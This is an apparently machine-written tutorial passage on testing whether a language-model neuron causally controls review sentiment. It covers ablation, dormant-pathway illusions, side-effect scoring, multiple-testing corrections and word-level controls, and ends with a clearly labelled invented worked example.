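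Ablation alone cannot distinguish a proportional counterweight from a backup that activates only when the component is missing, but amplifying the component can help. If the component's contribution to the logit doubles from 3 to 6, a proportional counterweight will subtract 4 instead of 2, so the logit will rise by only 1. A backup would stay inactive, so the logit would rise by 3.

Replacing a unit's activation can change it far more than it normally varies. Zeroing Yavuz's capital-city neurons, for example, changed their activations about 21 times as much as changing the question would. Replacing the activation with its average, or with values from other texts, is therefore a better test than zeroing of whether the model needs the information in a unit.

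If those replacements have no effect, the unit may still influence sentiment, with later units compensating for its loss. To test this, the experimenter can ablate the unit together with the later units whose contributions grow when it is missing. If sentiment changes far more than when those later units are ablated alone, the unit was contributing.

### Rule out a dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism that the model doesn't otherwise use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when experimenters change a combination of units.

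Suppose the value along direction A is 4 in a favourable review and −4 in a hostile one, but A has no effect on later layers. Direction B has a strong effect on later layers, but its value is always zero in ordinary text. Swapping the value along either direction between the two reviews therefore leaves the output unchanged. Now suppose an experimenter searches for a single direction to swap and finds the one halfway between them, d = (A + B)/√2. Moving the favourable review to the hostile review's value along d requires a shift of −8/√2, which changes the values along A and B by −4 each. A goes from 4 to 0 and B goes from 0 to −4, and the change in B turns the review hostile. The swap works only because it uses the difference along A to activate B, which is inactive in ordinary text, so the result does not show that the model stores sentiment along d.

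Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. Under either position, a successful swap alone is not enough to infer how the model normally produces its output.

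A single neuron is less exposed to this problem as long as the experimenter only gives it values from real texts, because there are no other units' values to combine with it. Pushing it beyond those values creates a similar problem. For example, a neuron that is inactive in every ordinary review might, when forced on, write a vector that makes later layers produce hostile text. It would pass the dose sweep and have a larger effect than the random units, but copying its activation from one real review to another would have no effect. Groups of units that an optimiser chose for their effect carry more risk, because the optimiser can select any pathway that produces the effect.

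### Score the target and the side effects separately

An overall score may not show what an intervention changed. Antverg and Belinkov counted a change as correct only if the model kept the word and changed its grammatical property, for example from "makes" to "made". When they shifted 50 units for gender in Spanish, 49% of predictions changed and 37% changed as intended, so about a quarter of the changes were unintended. Ablating the same 50 units changed 1% of predictions, none of them as intended.

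De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, measured side effects on the model's other predictions. In a recurrent network with 1,300 units, they learned which few units to overwrite, and with what values, so that a verb would change from singular to plural or back. They also penalised the difference between the original word probabilities p and the altered ones q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

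KL = Σ_w p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

The divergence is zero if the intervention changes nothing. Overwriting the units at every step without the penalty switched the verb in 99.8% of cases, with a divergence of 0.208. With the penalty, it switched the verb in 99.3% of cases and the divergence fell to 0.075, so almost two-thirds of the disturbance was avoidable. When several units can change sentiment, experimenters should compare their side effects at equal success rates instead of picking the unit with the largest effect.

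Raters who don't know which condition produced a text should judge its sentiment, and others should judge its topic, coherence and accuracy. A sentiment score that counts favourable words is unsuitable, because a unit that promotes those words will raise it by definition. It is better to ask raters whether the reviewer would buy the product again. The experimenter should also keep incoherent outputs in the analysis, since discarding them would hide cases where changing the unit damaged the text.

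Measuring each answer's logit separately also helps show whether a reversal comes mainly from promoting the new answer or from suppressing the old one. When Yavuz copied in activations from the first step of a question, the logit of the first step's answer typically rose by 4.1 and that of the correct answer fell by 3.7. Zeroing neurons mainly suppressed the correct answer, whose logit fell by 5.4 while that of the first step's answer rose by 2.7. He also recommends reporting the correct answer's initial lead.

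### Correct for the number of units tried

Suppose an experimenter tests the same 100 openings with and without a push to the unit. The push turns 20 reviews from hostile to favourable and 6 from favourable to hostile. McNemar's test uses only these 26 reviews and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. That probability is about 0.9%, which looks convincing for one unit.

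The result above is much less convincing if it was the best of many. The Holm correction accounts for this by sorting the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and comparing the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until one fails. Vankadaru and colleagues used it with McNemar's test for their 16 comparisons of medical models. With 16 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.003, so the result above would fail.

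Correcting for an entire search is usually impractical. With 442,368 neurons, the threshold would be about one in nine million, and ranking a unit against random units would take about nine million random pushes or more. The experimenter can avoid this by searching in two stages, first screening every neuron with a quick test, then fixing the list of the best 20 and testing those on new prompts. The correction then covers only 20 tests, with a threshold of 0.0025, which a unit can reach by beating 399 random units. Each prompt should count once, however many continuations the model writes for it, because continuations of the same prompt are not independent.

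### Tests for word-level effects

A unit could pass every step so far and still be tied to a surface statistic. For example, a unit that promotes "great", "love" and "perfect" will raise sentiment smoothly as the dose increases, raise it more than the random units do, and leave the topic unchanged.

#### Ban the words the unit promotes

The most direct test is to stop the model from using the words the unit promotes. The experimenter multiplies the unit's write direction by the output matrix, lists the few hundred tokens it promotes most, and sets their probabilities to zero both with and without the push. If the push still makes reviews favourable, the banned words were not essential. But the unit might promote synonyms missing from the list, so the ban should be broad and raters should check what replaced the banned words.

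A neater version removes the neuron's entire direct effect on the logits. The experimenter pushes the neuron as usual, which adds t·v to the residual stream, then subtracts t·v just before the model computes its logits. Any remaining effect must come from how later layers responded to the push. Those layers may also only promote words, so this test rules out the simplest version of the surface-statistic explanation but not every version.

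#### Hold the text fixed

Direct and indirect effects are useful here as well, with the text itself as the mediator. Let Y(t, w) be the log-odds that the model continues text w with a favourable sentence instead of a hostile one when the dose is t. Let w₀ be a passage that the unmodified model wrote and w₁ one that it wrote under the push. Then

Effect with the text held fixed = Y(t, w₀) − Y(0, w₀)

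Effect through the text = Y(0, w₁) − Y(0, w₀)

Pushing a unit's activation can change a generated review directly, or indirectly through the words the model has already written. Running the model on the same words with and without the push measures the direct effect. Having an unmodified model continue what the pushed model wrote measures the indirect effect. If nearly all the change comes through the text, the unit mainly starts the review in a certain tone.

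The two test sentences should not contain the words the unit promotes. For example, "I bought another for my sister" suggests a positive review and "I sent it back the next day" a negative one, but neither contains an obvious word of praise or criticism. A unit that controls sentiment should make the first sentence more likely relative to the second, while a unit that only promotes "great" should barely change the probability of either.

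#### Push only at the start

Stopping the push after the first sentence tests how long the effect lasts. However, a transformer keeps intermediate results from earlier positions, and attention heads can still read them after the push ends. The experimenter should therefore continue the text twice, once with those stored results and once after the unmodified model has processed the opening words afresh. If the review stays favourable in both versions, the words were enough to sustain the effect. If it stays favourable only in the first, the stored results carried an effect of the push that the words did not.

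De Cao and colleagues found evidence of such storage in their recurrent network. Overwriting about five units only at the subject switched the form of the later verb in 88.8% of cases. Most of the changed units soon returned almost to normal, so De Cao and colleagues suspect that these units set the grammatical number and other units then hold it. The words between the subject and the verb stayed the same, so the effect could not have come through them.

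#### Use prompts where words and meaning diverge

Negation can separate the two explanations because they predict opposite effects. After "The film was anything but", a unit that only promotes words like "great" makes the review more negative. A unit that makes the review positive should instead favour a word like "dull", because "anything but dull" is praise. "I can't say I" and "It would be wrong to call this" work the same way. The unmodified model must handle these constructions correctly, or a failure isn't evidence about the unit.

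Irony separates sentiment from vocabulary more fully, but it is harder to score. The prompt could introduce a reviewer who always complains about things he enjoys, as in "Dreadful book. It cost me two nights' sleep." If a sentiment unit controls content, raising it should produce more of these affectionate complaints, with fewer favourable words than usual. Only raters who understand the irony can judge the result, and a small model may be unable to write it.

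### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter screens a model for sentiment neurons, then tests the 20 best on 200 new openings for product reviews. The table shows the results for one of these neurons. Sentiment is scored from −100 (complete condemnation) to +100 (complete praise).

| Condition | Sentiment | Topic match | Coherence (1 to 5) | Favourable words per 100 |
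|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +10 | 94% | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Target pushed up | +52 | 92% | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Target pushed down | −30 | 92% | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Target replaced by its average | +9 | 94% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 399 random units pushed up, middle 95% | −2 to +19 | 89% to 95% | 4.1 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| 399 random units pushed down, middle 95% | −1 to +18 | 89% to 95% | 4.1 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 2.6 |

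If the neuron were only a detector, pushing it should give sentiment scores within the range of the random units, but both scores are far outside it. If none of the random units matches the neuron, p is 1/400, which just meets the threshold for testing 20 candidates. General damage is also a poor explanation, because 41 points of the effect reverse when the push is reversed and only 1 point is the same in both directions. Topic and coherence also stay within the range of the random units.

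The table doesn't show whether the neuron controls sentiment or only tracks a surface statistic. The rise in favourable words is consistent with both, because real praise contains such words too. Replacing the activation with its average has almost no effect, which could mean that the model doesn't rely on the neuron, that other units compensate, or that the neuron carried little sentiment here because the openings were neutral.

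The experimenter therefore runs the word-level tests with the upward push, which raised sentiment by 42 points in the main experiment.

| Test | Expected of a surface statistic | Expected of a control knob | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sentiment with the promoted words banned | Near 0 | Most of the 42 points | +9 |
| Change in log-odds of "bought another" over "sent it back", text held fixed | Near 0 | Clearly positive | +0.1 |
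| Change in sentiment after "anything but" and similar openings | Negative | Positive | −14 |

All three results favour the explanation that the unit tracks a surface statistic, and the negative one is the hardest to reconcile with the unit controlling content. The 9-point change that remains after the ban is harder to interpret. If the change varies between openings with a standard deviation of 60, its standard error is 60/√200, or about 4 points, so the remaining change is probably real. It could come from a small effect on the verdict or from synonyms that the experimenter forgot to ban.

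If the results had been +36, +0.9 and +25, the neuron would have counted as a way to control reviews of this kind. The average-replacement row would still have provided no evidence that the model needs the neuron.
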